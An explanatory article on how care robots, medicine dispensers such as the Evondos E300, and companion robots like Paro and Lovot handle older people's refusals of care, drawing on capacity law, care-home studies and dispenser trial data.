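# How care robots and assistive AI respond when older people refuse care

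## What a refusal of care is and what staff must do about it

Refusing care means rejecting an act of care in words or through physical action, such as saying no to a pill or pushing away a hand that reaches for a shirt button. It is common in nursing homes and in home care, especially among people with moderate or advanced dementia, and nurses and care assistants have routines for dealing with it. Care robots and assistive AI now do some of the same work, including dispensing medicines, lifting and feeding people, keeping them company, and monitoring their beds and rooms. Someone will eventually refuse each of these devices, so designers have to decide how the devices should respond. The legal and practical rules they start from were developed for care given by humans.

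### A morning wash

Mrs Adams, an invented example, is a nursing home resident in her eighties with advanced dementia. On an ordinary morning, she is lying in bed when a care assistant brings a basin and a flannel and tells her it is time for a wash. Mrs Adams says no. The assistant, who has four more people to get up before breakfast, folds back the blanket anyway. Mrs Adams grips it, goes stiff and turns her face to the wall.

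Mrs Adams has now refused in words and with her body. Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals*, count stiffening and gripping among the actions that carers perceive as refusals. They also point out that "refusal" implies a deliberate act, while a person who does not understand why somebody is pulling at her nightdress may simply be reacting. Some researchers prefer "rejection of care" or "resistiveness to care". The distinction changes little for the assistant in the first half-minute, because Mrs Adams does not want that hand on her blanket, whether she has decided against the wash or is frightened by it.

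If a robot arm, rather than the assistant, had held out the flannel and Mrs Adams had pushed it away, nobody could tell from the push alone whether she objected to the wash or to the arm. A person who refuses the machine is refusing the device itself and may still accept the same care from a human. If Mrs Adams objected to the arm, she needs a human carer, perhaps at once, but if she objected to the wash, she needs time, a different wash, or no wash today. Software that logs every push as "declined wash" will put false entries in her notes.

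Mrs Adams may be unable to give legally valid consent, but she can still show that she is willing (assent) or unwilling (dissent). Hung, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots*, relied on these signs when they brought two companion robots, the seal-shaped Paro and the wheeled Lovot, into Canadian care homes. One resident, Mr Lee, had advanced dementia, could not sign a consent form and had no relative to act for him. A care aide who knew him argued for including him because she had noticed him smiling and leaning forward while others handled the robot. During the sessions, staff and researchers kept watching for him to withdraw or turn away. Consent of this kind is ongoing, and reading it takes someone who knows the person, which rules out an agency worker on a first shift or a newly installed device.

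### Capacity, one decision at a time

How far Mrs Adams's "no" binds the staff depends largely on her decision-making capacity, her ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when it must be made. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the legal test for this. Staff must assume she has capacity until somebody establishes, on the balance of probabilities, that she lacks it. They must take all practicable steps to help her decide. They may not infer incapacity merely from her age, appearance or diagnosis, or from a choice that looks unwise.

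Under the Act she lacks capacity for a decision only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, even a temporary one, leaves her unable to do at least one of these things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision, including the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way;
- retain that information;
- use or weigh it;
- communicate a decision, by speech or any other means.

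The capacity test is easier to pass than it may look. A person can pass it if they understand an explanation in simple words or pictures, even if they remember it only briefly. Mrs Adams could well fail the test for a hip operation but pass it for a wash, and she might pass at eleven but fail at half past seven. A note in her record that she "lacks capacity" therefore cannot settle what the assistant should do this morning, or what a robot should do in the assistant's place.

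If Mrs Adams has capacity and refuses, the wash cannot go ahead. If she lacks capacity, the assistant may act in her best interests, but the Act requires the assistant to consider whether capacity is likely to return and to encourage Mrs Adams to take part as far as she can. The assistant must also take into account her past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would have influenced her, and, where practicable and appropriate, the views of relatives and other carers. Her present feelings count however severe the dementia, so her grip on the blanket is still evidence, even where it does not decide the matter.

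An assistant has the same protection as if Mrs Adams had validly consented to the wash, provided they take reasonable steps to check her capacity and reasonably believe that she lacks it and that the wash is in her best interests. The official explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* mention battery and assault among the claims this protection covers. It does not cover negligence.

A carer who uses force must meet a stricter test. Restraint generally means anything that limits a person's freedom of movement and that the person cannot easily remove or escape. Section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, in the text current to 13 August 2026, defines it more broadly. A carer restrains someone by using or threatening force to get an act done that the person resists, or by restricting the person's movement, whether or not she resists. Holding Mrs Adams's wrists to wash her is therefore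 restraint, and so is warning her that the carer will do so. The carer must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to her, and it must be proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. The Act's explanatory notes give the examples of pulling someone away from a road and administering sedatives to carry out treatment. The risk of harm from one missed wash would hardly meet the standard, though the risk from faeces on broken skin might.

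If Mrs Adams lacks capacity, the decision may belong to a representative, a person legally entitled to decide for her. In England and Wales, this is either an attorney she appointed while she still had capacity or a deputy the court appointed. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not protect staff who go against a decision within the representative's authority unless, while the court considers the question, they are giving life-sustaining treatment or preventing a serious deterioration. An attorney can decide about care only when Mrs Adams lacks capacity or the attorney reasonably believes she does, and must meet the same conditions of necessity and proportionality before authorising restraint.

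### The right to refuse in American nursing homes

American care homes that take part in Medicare or Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, must follow federal regulations. The eCFR's *Requirements for States and Long Term Care Facilities*, current to 10 July 2026, gives each resident the right "to request, refuse, and/or discontinue treatment". Inspectors check compliance under tag F578 of their manual, the *Appendix PP State Operations Manual* (2023). It is arguable whether a morning wash is treatment, but residents also have the right to choose their schedules, including when they sleep and wake, consistent with their interests, assessments and care plan, and to exercise their rights without coercion or reprisal. Unless a resident's medical symptoms require it, homes may not use physical or chemical restraints for discipline or for convenience, such as an assistant's need to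 get to four remaining residents.

These resident-rights provisions deal mainly with who holds the right, and they have no equivalent of the English four-part test. A resident whom no court has found incompetent can delegate decisions to a representative and, subject to state law, withdraw that authority. If a court finds a resident incompetent, the resident's rights pass to the representative it appoints, but only as far as the court judged necessary, and the representative must still consider what the resident wants. Under the eCFR text, a home may not let a representative make decisions beyond the authority given by the resident or the court. A daughter who tells the assistant by telephone to go ahead and wash her mother may have no such authority.

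The same regulations define neglect as the failure to provide services necessary to avoid physical harm, pain or distress. Abuse includes the wilful infliction of injury or intimidation with resulting harm. Staff risk being accused of neglect if they walk away every morning and of abuse if they press on. Backhouse and colleagues concluded that carers in such a relationship can find it hard to tell where neglect or abuse begins.

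### Dissent when capacity is missing

In the United Kingdom, a person's objection to care, or lack of one, recently gained legal weight. Care that deprives someone of liberty under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights needs formal authorisation. From 2014, courts applied the "acid test" from the Cheshire West case, under which a person was deprived of liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, whether or not she minded. On 2 June 2026, seven Supreme Court justices unanimously overruled that decision. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, courts must now consider many factors together. If someone without legal capacity has a basic understanding of her living circumstances and shows that she accepts them, that opinion should be respected. Nobody may infer consent where there is serious doubt.

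*UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*, government guidance published on 15 June, includes refusing care and pushing staff away during care among its examples of objection. Any objection points towards a deprivation of liberty, and staff should refer the case to the local authority or the Court of Protection if the person wavers or they are unsure whether she objects. The guidance does not treat compliance as consent, since sedation, fear or the wish not to be a burden can keep a person quiet. Weeks of refusals behind a locked door are evidence that a care home may have become a place of confinement, though a single refused wash does not make it one.

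The change disadvantages residents who do not object, or whose objections nobody notices. The government expects far fewer authorisations in the long run. Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. Courts are still working out what protects people who now fall outside Article 5. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) reports on a case about twin sisters in which the judge considered what Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life, requires for people in that position.

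### What staff do next

The assistant still has to decide what to do with the basin, and for that she can use the working routine of care staff. Backhouse and colleagues documented much of this routine by interviewing 12 care-home workers from six homes in the East of England and 20 people looking after a relative or friend at home.

She first lets go of the blanket and steps back. One care worker in the interviews recalled a man sitting wet in his chair who would not have let staff change him "without extreme violence". They left him, though they were unhappy about it, and he later let them change him.

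Then she looks for a cause. *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals* (Backhouse, Killett and colleagues, 2025) lists pain, hunger, thirst, discomfort, depression and hallucinations, along with things the carer does, such as acting too quickly or not listening. Mrs Adams may be cold, or her hip may hurt when somebody rolls her over. She may also not recognise the assistant and think a stranger has come in and uncovered her.

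In re-approach, staff stop when a person refuses care and offer it again later or in another way. The workers in the 2022 interviews replaced showers with strip washes, and one family preferred their relative to grow a beard rather than be distressed by shaving. Staff also played tasks down, promising "just" to check a pad before a cup of tea, which falls somewhere between reassurance and trickery.

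If Mrs Adams still refuses, a colleague may try, ideally the one who knows her best. Homes sometimes send two people, and one pair had learned that only one of them should talk, because the resident could not cope with instructions from both.

Whatever happens, the assistant should record what she offered, how Mrs Adams refused, what seemed wrong and what helped. In England, the June 2026 guidance directs people who assess a resident's wishes to review these notes thoroughly, and they could easily miss a refusal that nobody wrote down.

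The last step is escalation, which means referring the refusal to a person with the authority to decide what happens next, such as the nurse in charge, a doctor or the representative. Delay is risky because repeated refusals can lead to poor hygiene and damaged skin, and in some cases to sedation, restraint or hospital admission.

Overriding a refusal means carrying on with the care despite it. Two of the twenty family carers interviewed did this. One daughter cut her mother's nails as fast as she could while her mother protested that it hurt. Carers at home often have no colleague who can take over. The true proportion who override refusals is probably higher, because people who knowingly force care on someone are unlikely to volunteer for an interview about it.

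The 2025 review, which drew on 71 sources and 15 further interviews, concluded that the gentler methods work because people with dementia accept help more readily when they trust the carer and feel safe. This explanation is plausible, but the reviewers rated only six of their sources high for rigour.

### How staff speak, and how often residents resist

Better evidence exists for the habit of elderspeak, a simplified, overly endearing and patronising way of talking to older people. *The two faces of elderspeak*, a 2026 review, lists collective pronouns ("we need to take our medicine"), exaggerated intonation and diminutives among its examples. In training, staff learn to say "you", speak in a neutral adult tone, and explain the task slowly without babying the listener.

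Kristine Williams and colleagues tested such training in *A Communication Intervention to Reduce Resistiveness in Dementia Care* (2017). They randomised 13 nursing homes to training or control and filmed 29 staff members caring for 27 residents with dementia, in 42 pairings. They filmed before the training, after it and three months later, though not every pair appeared at each stage. Coders classed the staff's communication as normal speech, elderspeak or silence, and the residents' behaviour as cooperative or resistive.

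| | Before training | Change after training | Change at three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderspeak | 34.6% | −13.6 points | −12.2 points |
| Resistance to care | 35.7% | −15.3 points | −13.4 points |

In the statistical model, the training reduced elderspeak by about 12 points. Resistance fell by a little over four points for every ten-point drop in elderspeak.

The first of those links is supported by randomisation. The evidence for the second is weaker, because the two things changed together and staff may use less baby talk with a resident who is calm for some other reason. Results also varied widely between individuals, with a standard deviation of 32.4 points for the change in resistance after training, about twice the average change. Still, the trial gives good reason to doubt that resistance is simply a symptom of the resident's illness. Part of it seems to be a response to how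 the carer speaks, and a talking pill dispenser that announces "time for our tablets" could plausibly provoke some of the refusals it records.

### Whose "no"

AI safety researchers use the word "corrigible" for machines that accept refusal, and have some formal models of them. A corrigible system lets the people entitled to do so stop, correct or change it, and does not work against them. Those people are among its principals, the people whose instructions its designers intend it to follow.

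It is easy to say whose refusal counts when a robot has only one principal, meaning a person or organisation whose instructions it acts on. Mrs Adams's robot has several: Mrs Adams, the assistant, the company that runs the home, and her daughter, who may or may not hold a power of attorney. If Mrs Adams pushes the robot's arm away and her daughter tells it to continue, whose decision counts?

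## Medicine-dispensing robots in home care: what happens to an untaken dose

A medicine dispenser is much simpler than a robot arm holding a flannel. It stands on a table in someone's home, holds a roll of sachets that a pharmacy has filled, and releases a sachet when the user presses a button. The user can refuse a dose by not pressing the button. This avoids a physical struggle, but an unpressed button is harder to interpret than a hand pushing back, and the nurse who has to interpret it is usually somewhere else.

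The Evondos E300, made by the Finnish company Evondos, shows in some detail how such a machine handles a dose that nobody takes.

### From the reminder to the locked compartment

Rantanen, Parkkari and colleagues (2017), in *An In-home Advanced Robotic System to Manage Elderly Home-care Patients' Medications*, describe how a dispensing robot handles each dose. At the programmed time, the robot plays a spoken reminder and a sound, lights its button and shows written instructions on its screen. When the user presses the button, the robot dispenses a sachet with the tablets due at that hour. If she does not take the sachet within a set period, the robot moves it into a locked canister, and the telecare system (the software that links the robot to the care provider) notifies the home care unit. A nurse can then phone her, or visit and give her the dose.

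The undated manual that Evondos supplies to Swedish care organisations gives the timings and shows how much of this staff settle in advance.

| Stage | What the machine does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Checks that the roll belongs to this user | The prescription, the dose times, and whether she should have a dispenser at all |
| Reminder | Plays sounds and lights the button | The volume, and whether she may snooze the reminder |
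| Button press | Releases the sachet that is due | Whether she may release it herself, needs a personal key, or must wait for staff |
| Time window | Keeps the sachet available from one hour before the dose time to two hours after it | Whether to use a stricter window, from 15 minutes before to one hour after |
| Untaken dose | Locks the sachet away when the window closes | Nothing at this point |
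| Alert | Contacts the people on a list by phone call, text message and, if they have given an address, email | Who is on the list, and who takes charge of the alert |
| Afterwards | Offers the next sachet as usual | Whether she still needs the missed dose, and what to do about it |

A clock alone triggers the locking. The machine sends the same alert whether the user is asleep, out shopping or determined never to swallow another tablet, and whether the sachet holds a heart drug or a vitamin. (Researchers have programmed an experimental reminder robot to weigh a refusal against the harm of a missed dose, but the dispenser has no such rules.)

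How long an alert lasts can affect whether anyone notices a refusal. In the system that Rantanen and colleagues studied, an alarm stayed active until someone had resolved its cause. Under the Swedish manual's weaker rule for untaken doses, the system deletes the alarm at the next dose. Suppose a woman takes tablets at 08:00 and 19:00 and doesn't take the morning sachet. Her window closes at 10:00, and the system alerts the people on her contact list, going through the list at most twice. If nobody responds, it records that it found no contact person. It would normally repeat the message eight hours later, at 18:00, but by default it sends repeats only between 08:00 and 16:00. At 19:00 the evening dose clears the alarm. A busy team could miss her refusal unless somebody later reads the log or wonders about the sachet in the compartment.

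The compartment for untaken doses holds six sachets, and once it is full, the dispenser releases nothing more until staff empty it. Someone who refuses all three daily doses would fill it in two days. The system sends separate alerts for repeated untaken doses and for a full compartment, and the manual suggests that staff may then need to find out why the person is not taking their medicine.

### The pilot in Espoo

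Digi-HTA's *Evondos Medication Dispensing Service* (2019), a Finnish public assessment, found only one peer-reviewed study of the dispenser, a pilot by Rantanen and colleagues that Evondos funded. It ran in Espoo in 2013 and 2014. The researchers first put dispensers in the rooms of 17 nursing home patients, where staff could help if the machine jammed, and corrected faults as they arose. Then 27 patients used the dispenser at home for an average of 27 days.

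| | Nursing home (17 patients) | Own home (27 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to press the button | 1,371 | 2,090 |
| Presses that delivered a sachet | 1,344 | 2,075 |
| Failures to deliver a sachet | 27 | 15 |
| Delivered sachets that the patient did not remove | 5 | 12 |
| Sachets removed on time | 97.7% | 98.7% |

In both groups, the successful presses and the machine's failures add up exactly to the number of alerts, which would mean that nobody ignored any of the 3,461 alerts. That would be remarkable even among keen patients, and one nurse reported that a patient had missed medicine after the machine's audio instructions stopped.

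Nurses recruited only home patients they judged committed to treatment and to taking medicines, and the researchers excluded anyone whose voluntary participation was in doubt. Even so, 18% of the home group said that before the trial they missed doses at least twice a week. The pilot had no control group, but it gives some support to the idea that a reminder and a button help forgetful people who want to take their tablets. It provides very little evidence about people who refuse them, and Rantanen and colleagues called for research on less committed patients.

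Two of the 29 people who started the home phase did refuse, and neither appears in the table. One left after a day because of a lack of trust, and the other left after a week because of a fear of technology. These reasons suggest that both refused the machine and may have been willing to take the same tablets from a nurse. According to a nurse, a third patient said "I need a human being, not a machine". The nurse quoted this to explain why the device was not easy to use, so a wish for human contact was recorded as a usability problem.

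In its manual, Evondos describes its dispenser as suitable for people who are not reluctant to take their medication, and it does not market the machine as a solution to refusal. It advises against the dispenser for people with severe dementia who cannot take the doses it releases, and for people who get anxious at its sounds and lights, such as some who hallucinate. The care organisation has to judge whom the dispenser suits.

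But staff make that judgement at the start, and people can change afterwards. For *Care relationships at stake* (2018), Nakrem, Solbjør and colleagues interviewed 21 professionals who had worked with dispensers in Norway, mostly a carousel type that nurses fill by hand each week. A nurse assistant recalled a woman with dementia who could not handle her dispenser and unplugged it, and concluded that the service should have introduced it earlier in her dementia. That may be right, but the woman may also have understood that unplugging the dispenser would stop the noise.

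### Forgotten, refused or thrown away

Three invented users each have a sachet due at eight in the morning. Mr Berg sleeps until noon. Mrs Lind doesn't press the button because the sachet contains a diuretic, which would make her need the toilet during the long bus ride she has ahead. Mr Aalto presses the button, carries his sachet to the kitchen and drops it in the bin.

The dispenser will report an untaken dose for both Mr Berg and Mrs Lind, without distinguishing between their cases, and a taken dose for Mr Aalto. Evondos states in its manual that the service registers a medicine as taken when the sachet leaves the hatch, and cannot monitor swallowing. Rantanen and colleagues likewise assumed that patients had swallowed what they collected. If Mrs Lind had collected her sachet and left out only the diuretic, the log would show a complete dose, and her doctor might not know why her ankles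 were still swelling.

At a 2025 event for connecting health record systems, Evondos linked its newer Anna dispenser to other companies' care software. According to FHIR Demo's *An Automatic Medicine Dispensing Robot and Service* (2025), the link reported "medication taken" and "medication not taken", and separately passed on a client's request for contact with a caregiver. A nurse who opens the other system will not find a category for refusal. Official descriptions can also omit refusal. Nordic Welfare Centre's *Views on sustainable (digital) health care and care* describes alerts for doses that people miss "due to forgetfulness".

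A second button meaning "I don't want this" would distinguish at least some refusals from oversleeping. A press could not show whether the user has the capacity to refuse, and some people would press the button just to stop the noise, but the nurse would know what to ask about first.

### What the lock takes from the user

Digi-HTA explains that the machine keeps missed medicines locked away so that the client cannot take them later and risk an overdose. Turjamaa, Vaismoradi and colleagues (2022) held focus groups with 62 Finnish home care workers for *Home care professionals' experiences of successful implementation, use and competence needs*. Before the robots came, one of these workers had constantly feared that clients with memory disorders were taking medicines at the wrong time.

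The lock also shuts out a user who has changed her mind. Re-approach works only if the dose is still available later. With the normal window, an eight o'clock dose is available until ten. In their trial of the Evondos robot, Kajander-Unkuri et al. (2023) note that only professionals can open the machine after a missed dose, so if Mrs Lind misses her bus and wants her tablets at half past ten, she has to ask for them. That delay is sensible for some drugs, but the machine applies the same deadline to everything in the sachet, including drugs for which half an hour makes no difference.

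The Medido, a dispenser from the same company group, gives the user far more control. It signals every ten minutes and notifies the caregiver after 75 minutes without a response. Under the Dutch procedures in Evondos's leaflet for clients, the user can release doses early to take with her when she goes out, and can still release a missed pouch up to an hour before the next dose. If she does not, the machine dispenses it with the next dose but cuts open only the new pouch. The leaflet tells her to ask her healthcare provider whether she should still take the missed dose. Receiving two doses at once could be dangerous for someone who forgets this advice.

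The E300 is difficult for its user to turn off. The power switch is inside the locked medicine compartment. If she unplugs the machine, it gives a spoken warning and a sound, alerts staff after an hour, and runs on its battery for 24 hours. Travel mode releases up to four days' worth of sachets in advance, but clients normally can't use it without staff permission, so she may need a member of staff to take out her sachets before a trip. According to a worker in the Finnish focus groups, one client said she would throw the robot out of the window if she did not get help quickly with its terrible alarm sound.

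Staff can lower the volume, choose a calmer set of sounds, or deactivate the dispenser, either at the machine or from the telecare system. They can also switch it to assisted mode, which silences it and turns it into a locked medicine cupboard that only staff can use. This would suit a person who accepts tablets from a nurse but cannot stand the machine. The user can send a request for contact, but must still wait for someone to act on it.

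### A nurse on the screen

Some services have added a camera to the dispenser. According to the City of Helsinki's *Video connection to an automatic medicine dispenser*, a carer calls the client through the dispenser at an agreed time, can release the pouch remotely, and stays on the line while the client takes the medicine. The city offers this to people who need supervision with their medicines but do not yet need home visits for that purpose. It tried the service for over a year with 22 clients and reports that most were very satisfied.

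A video call would probably catch Mr Aalto taking his dose to the bin, though a determined person can still hide a tablet in a cheek. It also lets a person tell someone that they are refusing and why, and get an answer. There is little independent evidence on these calls. FinCCHTA's *Evondos medicine-dispensing service* (2023), an updated Finnish assessment, relied on the company's information and did not cover the video model.

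How the nurse speaks on such a call affects how much of the decision stays with the client. Ilomäki and Ruusuvuori (2022) studied this in *Preserving client autonomy when guiding medicine taking in telehomecare*, using conversation analysis, which follows a recorded exchange turn by turn, including glances, gestures and pauses. They worked from 14 recorded video calls in Finnish home care and published two extracts, both with the same client. The calls ran on a tablet computer, and the medicines were kept separately.

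In one call the tablet was in the living room and the medicines were in the kitchen. The nurse asked straight away, "well would you go and take that evening medication of yours". The client raised her eyebrows, frowned and answered *jasso*, a Finnish response to news. The nurse repeated part of the request, and the client then asked where the medicine was and got up to fetch it.

Before the other call, somebody had moved the tablet to the kitchen table. A different nurse brought up the medicine and asked whether the client had already taken it. The client looked towards it, reached for it and answered. The nurse waited until then to suggest that she could take it. Ilomäki and Ruusuvuori argue that this stepwise approach, with the medicine within sight, kept the client in charge of what she was doing.

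The nurse, the wording and the position of the tablet all changed between the two calls, so it is unclear which change helped. Neither extract shows a refusal, but a nurse who asks before she instructs gives the client a natural place to say "I'd rather not today". "Would you go and take it" is also a question, but the nurse's repetition showed that she expected the client to comply.

### Feeling tied down, and feeling watched

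A dispenser can restrict even someone who never refuses a tablet. Airola and Rasi (2020), in *Domestication of a robotic medication-dispensing service among older people in Finnish Lapland*, interviewed and observed 11 people, including service users (average age 81) and health workers. They concluded that the robot had fitted well into users' daily lives, though users sometimes felt limited by it. Workers in the Finnish focus groups also said that clients who wanted to shop or visit friends could not take the robot along, and they worried that fewer visits would make clients lonelier. One client, however, was glad of the robot because she disliked having so many professionals in her home.

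In the Norwegian interviews, a dispenser's alarms led one nurse to discover why her patient was missing doses. The two had agreed that the dispenser would stay open from eight to nine in the morning, but then its alarm went off several days running. The nurse realised that the woman slept late and had agreed to that time because she was too embarrassed to say so, not because she meant to refuse her tablets.

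A nurse could quickly solve that problem with a kind word and a new dose time. But the woman had chosen to keep her sleeping habits private, and the dispenser revealed them without her having any say. Nakrem and colleagues found that the professionals saw this kind of monitoring as a way to fit care to patients' needs, not as a problem. It was unclear whether patients knew how much the machine could reveal. The researchers interviewed no patients, and managers helped recruit some of the professionals, so enthusiasts may have been overrepresented.

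### Fewer visits, more machines

Care providers buy dispensers largely to reduce home visits, and the dispensers do reduce them. Kajander-Unkuri et al. followed 64 clients in Eastern Finland before and after they received the robot. In five days before the robots arrived, staff made 878 home visits that involved medicines. Two months into the robots' use, they made 66, a drop from nearly 14 visits per client to roughly one. In a comparison group of 46 clients without robots, the number went from 670 to 668. The study was not randomised. Clients chose whether to have the robot, and staff did not propose it to people with memory disorders. As in the Espoo pilot, the people most likely to struggle with the robot or reject it were largely missing.

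More recent data suggest that calls replace some visits. *Successful implementation of an automated medication dispensing and telecommunication service* (Lassenius, Liljeroos and colleagues, presented in Vienna in November 2026) compared each Finnish user of a combined dispensing and calling device with three matched non-users. Users' physical home care contacts fell by 24% and their remote contacts rose by 72% relative to the non-users. After the cost of the device, the saving was about €3,200 per patient a year. The abstract does not name the device, and three of its four authors work for companies.

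The figures for overall scale come from the supplier, Evondos. In a press release on its British launch, it reports more than 700 care organisations and local authorities as customers in the Nordic countries, the Netherlands and the UK, and over 100 million dispensed pouches. It also claims annualised savings of £1.46 million in Medway, in south-east England. According to a case study on Futurescot that Evondos supplied, 23% of home care clients in the Finnish region of North Karelia have a dispenser. These are marketing figures, but they suggest that dispensers have become an ordinary part of home care in some places.

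At each cancelled visit, someone might have noticed tablets under a cushion or asked why a client had stopped taking her pills. When staff come once a week, they rely more on alerts to learn about untaken doses, but Mr Aalto's dispenser will never send one.

### What a nurse may do after an alert

Public descriptions of these services are vague about what happens after a dose goes untaken. According to the City of Reykjavík's *Medication dispensers*, staff receive a notification and "can respond appropriately". Digi-HTA advises each provider to draw up an action plan for alerts, covering, for example, who checks them and who makes extra visits. The manual has staff establish whether the client still needs the medicine in the compartment, but gives no instructions for when the client needs it and refuses.

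The nurse must therefore first find out what happened, by phone, by video or at the door. If the client forgot, the nurse can check with the prescriber or a pharmacist whether a late dose is safe and, if it is, give it by hand. If the client refused, the nurse needs to know why. A tablet may be too big to swallow, or the client may be tired of the machine. Mrs Lind needs someone to ask her doctor whether she can take her diuretic after the bus ride. That change may well end her "non-adherence" at once.

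In England, a client who has the capacity to decide about the medicine can keep refusing it. The nurse can explain the medicine, offer it again later and tell the prescriber. Repeating the reminder until the client gives in would show little respect for the decision, whether the nurse or the dispenser does it.

If Mrs Adams lacks capacity, the best-interests rules that applied to washing her also apply to giving her tablets, and holding her still to get one into her mouth would be restraint. Staff can also ask the prescriber to replace a tablet with a liquid, or to stop medicines that no longer help much.

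### Hiding medicine in food

Staff sometimes consider covert medication, which means hiding a medicine, usually in food or drink, so that the person does not know she is taking it. This overrides her refusal without visible force and removes her chance to object again.

In England, staff may not do this to a person who has the capacity to refuse the medicine. For anyone else the Mental Capacity Act applies, along with guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), including its 2017 guideline on medicines for adults who receive social care in the community. In practice the conditions are these:

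- Someone has assessed the person's capacity to decide about this medicine and found that she lacks it.
- She has not refused the medicine in a valid and applicable advance decision, made while she still had capacity.
- The prescriber has considered other options, including stopping the medicine.
- A best-interests meeting has agreed to the plan, with the views of the people who know her. If an attorney or deputy has authority over the decision, staff need that person's agreement.
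- A pharmacist has advised on how to give it, since crushing a tablet or mixing it with food can change how the drug works.
- The care plan authorises care workers to do it and gives them clear instructions, and the team regularly reviews whether it is still necessary.

If a care worker decides on her own to stir a crushed tablet into yoghurt because the alert has gone off three days in a row, she meets none of these conditions, even if her motive is kind.

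A dispenser cannot medicate anyone covertly on its own, since it announces each dose aloud. In assisted mode, however, it is silent, and a care worker can take out the sachet and mix its contents into breakfast. Because the system registers a dose as taken when the sachet leaves the hatch, the log may show every dose as taken even if the person has refused all the doses they knew about. Staff have to record the refusals and the covert doses somewhere else, or the next reviewer may conclude that the person has started accepting their medicine.

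## Companion robots that residents reject or ignore

A resident who refuses a robotic seal does not miss any prescribed treatment, so staff can accept the refusal. But staff often cannot tell whether a resident has refused a companion robot, and residents refuse them for reasons that may have little to do with the robot itself.

The robotic seal Paro weighs 2.5 kg, squeaks, and moves its head and tail a little, but it stays where staff put it. Lovot, a robotic pet on wheels, can follow people and approach them for a hug. SARA, a humanoid robot for care homes, plays music, quizzes and exercise videos, and staff push it to the person they choose.

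### Who brings the robot and who takes it away

Residents seldom fetch a companion robot themselves, so whoever brings it decides who might want it. In one of the Canadian homes where Hung and colleagues worked, recreation staff invited only English-speaking residents to sessions with Paro, a robotic seal, because they felt more comfortable leading conversations in English. They had in effect turned the robot down on behalf of Mrs Zhang, an 85-year-old Mandarin speaker, who sat by herself and smiled as she watched the others. When a researcher offered her the seal, she hugged and kissed it and told it about her white cat.

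*Use of a Social Robot (LOVOT) for Persons With Dementia* (Dinesen, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of Lovot with 42 residents of three Danish nursing homes. Twelve of them met the robot individually about twice a week for four weeks, and 30 met it in small groups for twelve weeks. Covid restrictions kept the researchers out, so care staff ran the sessions, rated the residents' moods and wrote the observations. By these ratings, residents tended to look happier after a session than before it, but their general well-being showed no clinically significant change. Seven of the 70 people assessed for the study did not like the robot.

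Staff had to interpret some ambiguous signs. One woman wept when she held the robot Lovot, and staff took her tears for joy. Other residents also cried, and the researchers counted this as overstimulation. Another woman looked at the robot and said "Yes", but staff thought her mind was elsewhere. When a man reacted violently after being with Lovot, staff quickly took him away rather than the robot. He lived there and the robot was there only temporarily, so removing the robot would seem fairer, unless other residents were still enjoying it.

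### Frau Hermann and the seal

Ahlin and Mann (2025), in *Ambiguous animals, ambivalent carers and arbitrary care collectives*, describe in unusual detail a refusal by Frau Hermann (a pseudonym), a 75-year-old patient at a hospital dialysis unit in Austria. She did not have dementia. She lived alone and often saw nobody on the days between treatments. Every other day she had dialysis for about four hours, always in the same bed, in a room with three other patients.

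The unit had a Paro because its psychologist had seen a nearby nursing home present one. The head of the unit liked the idea but did not have €4,000. The psychologist therefore approached a pharmaceutical company and told it that the seal might make patients more likely to take their medicines. The company paid, and she named the seal Stella after the company. None of the staff reported training in how to use the robot.

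The psychologist asked the head nurse to offer Stella to patients. The head nurse could not stand the robot and had moral objections to an artificial animal that imitates feelings. She offered it to one man as a joke, asking whether he needed a cuddle and then saying she had a cuddly toy. He said it was "too cool" for him, and they both laughed. His refusal of this joking offer is weak evidence about whether he would have liked the robot.

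Frau Hermann did like Stella, the robot seal, although she knew it was a machine. On 1 March 2017, Mann watched her brush the seal's fur as it lay on her chest. "I have utterly fallen in love with these eyes," Frau Hermann said.

Five days later, at the daily round, a nurse mentioned a note in which Frau Hermann said she no longer wanted the seal because she was embarrassed. A second nurse said she understood, because the other patients had been shaking their heads. Staff thought it was a pity but did not discuss it further.

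Ahlin and Mann explain the change with what they call an "arbitrary care collective", in which people who are neither carers nor family but happen to be present, such as the patients in the next beds, can decide whether someone keeps using a robot. They also blame Frau Hermann's new boyfriend. In 2022, a senior kidney doctor recalled that the boyfriend had spoken badly of the seal and told her that she wasn't a baby anymore.

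The doctor remembered the boyfriend arriving in the autumn of the year Mann was there, which would be about six months after the refusal. Either the doctor had the date wrong, or the boyfriend could only have reinforced a decision Frau Hermann had already made. The head-shaking is better evidence, because a nurse mentioned it at the time. Even so, we know Frau Hermann's reasons only from staff, and none of the other patients brought up the robot in their interviews.

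Frau Hermann's original enthusiasm may not have been entirely her own either. The doctor remembered her as the only patient who had asked for the seal. But at a heated staff lunch two weeks after the refusal, a nurse recalled telling her she didn't need it and hearing in reply that the doctor had "talked about it so much". Some people on the ward had encouraged her to take the robot and others to give it up.

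Frau Hermann had the capacity to decide, so staff were right to stop bringing the seal. Her embarrassment was a reason to avoid an audience, but she may still have wanted the seal, so staff could have asked her once whether she would like it behind a screen or in another room. Asking again every other day would have put pressure on her.

### What staff say about SARA

More recently, *Healthcare professionals’ experiences with the SARA robot in long-term care* (Zuurbier and Smaling, 2025) reported online interviews with seven staff members in early 2024, typically lasting about half an hour each. Four worked for a Dutch dementia care organisation and three for one that supports people with intellectual disabilities. The researchers found the first organisation through their own network and the second through SARA's supplier, and a contact person at each invited the staff. The researchers interviewed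 no residents and may well have missed staff who disliked the robot, though those who took part gave it a moderate average score of 6.8 out of 10.

Staff in both settings said that some residents did not accept SARA. A team manager in disability care described a resident who would not do movement exercises with the robot and felt that staff who wanted to talk or exercise should come in person: "You must work for your money." The manager said staff accept such refusals.

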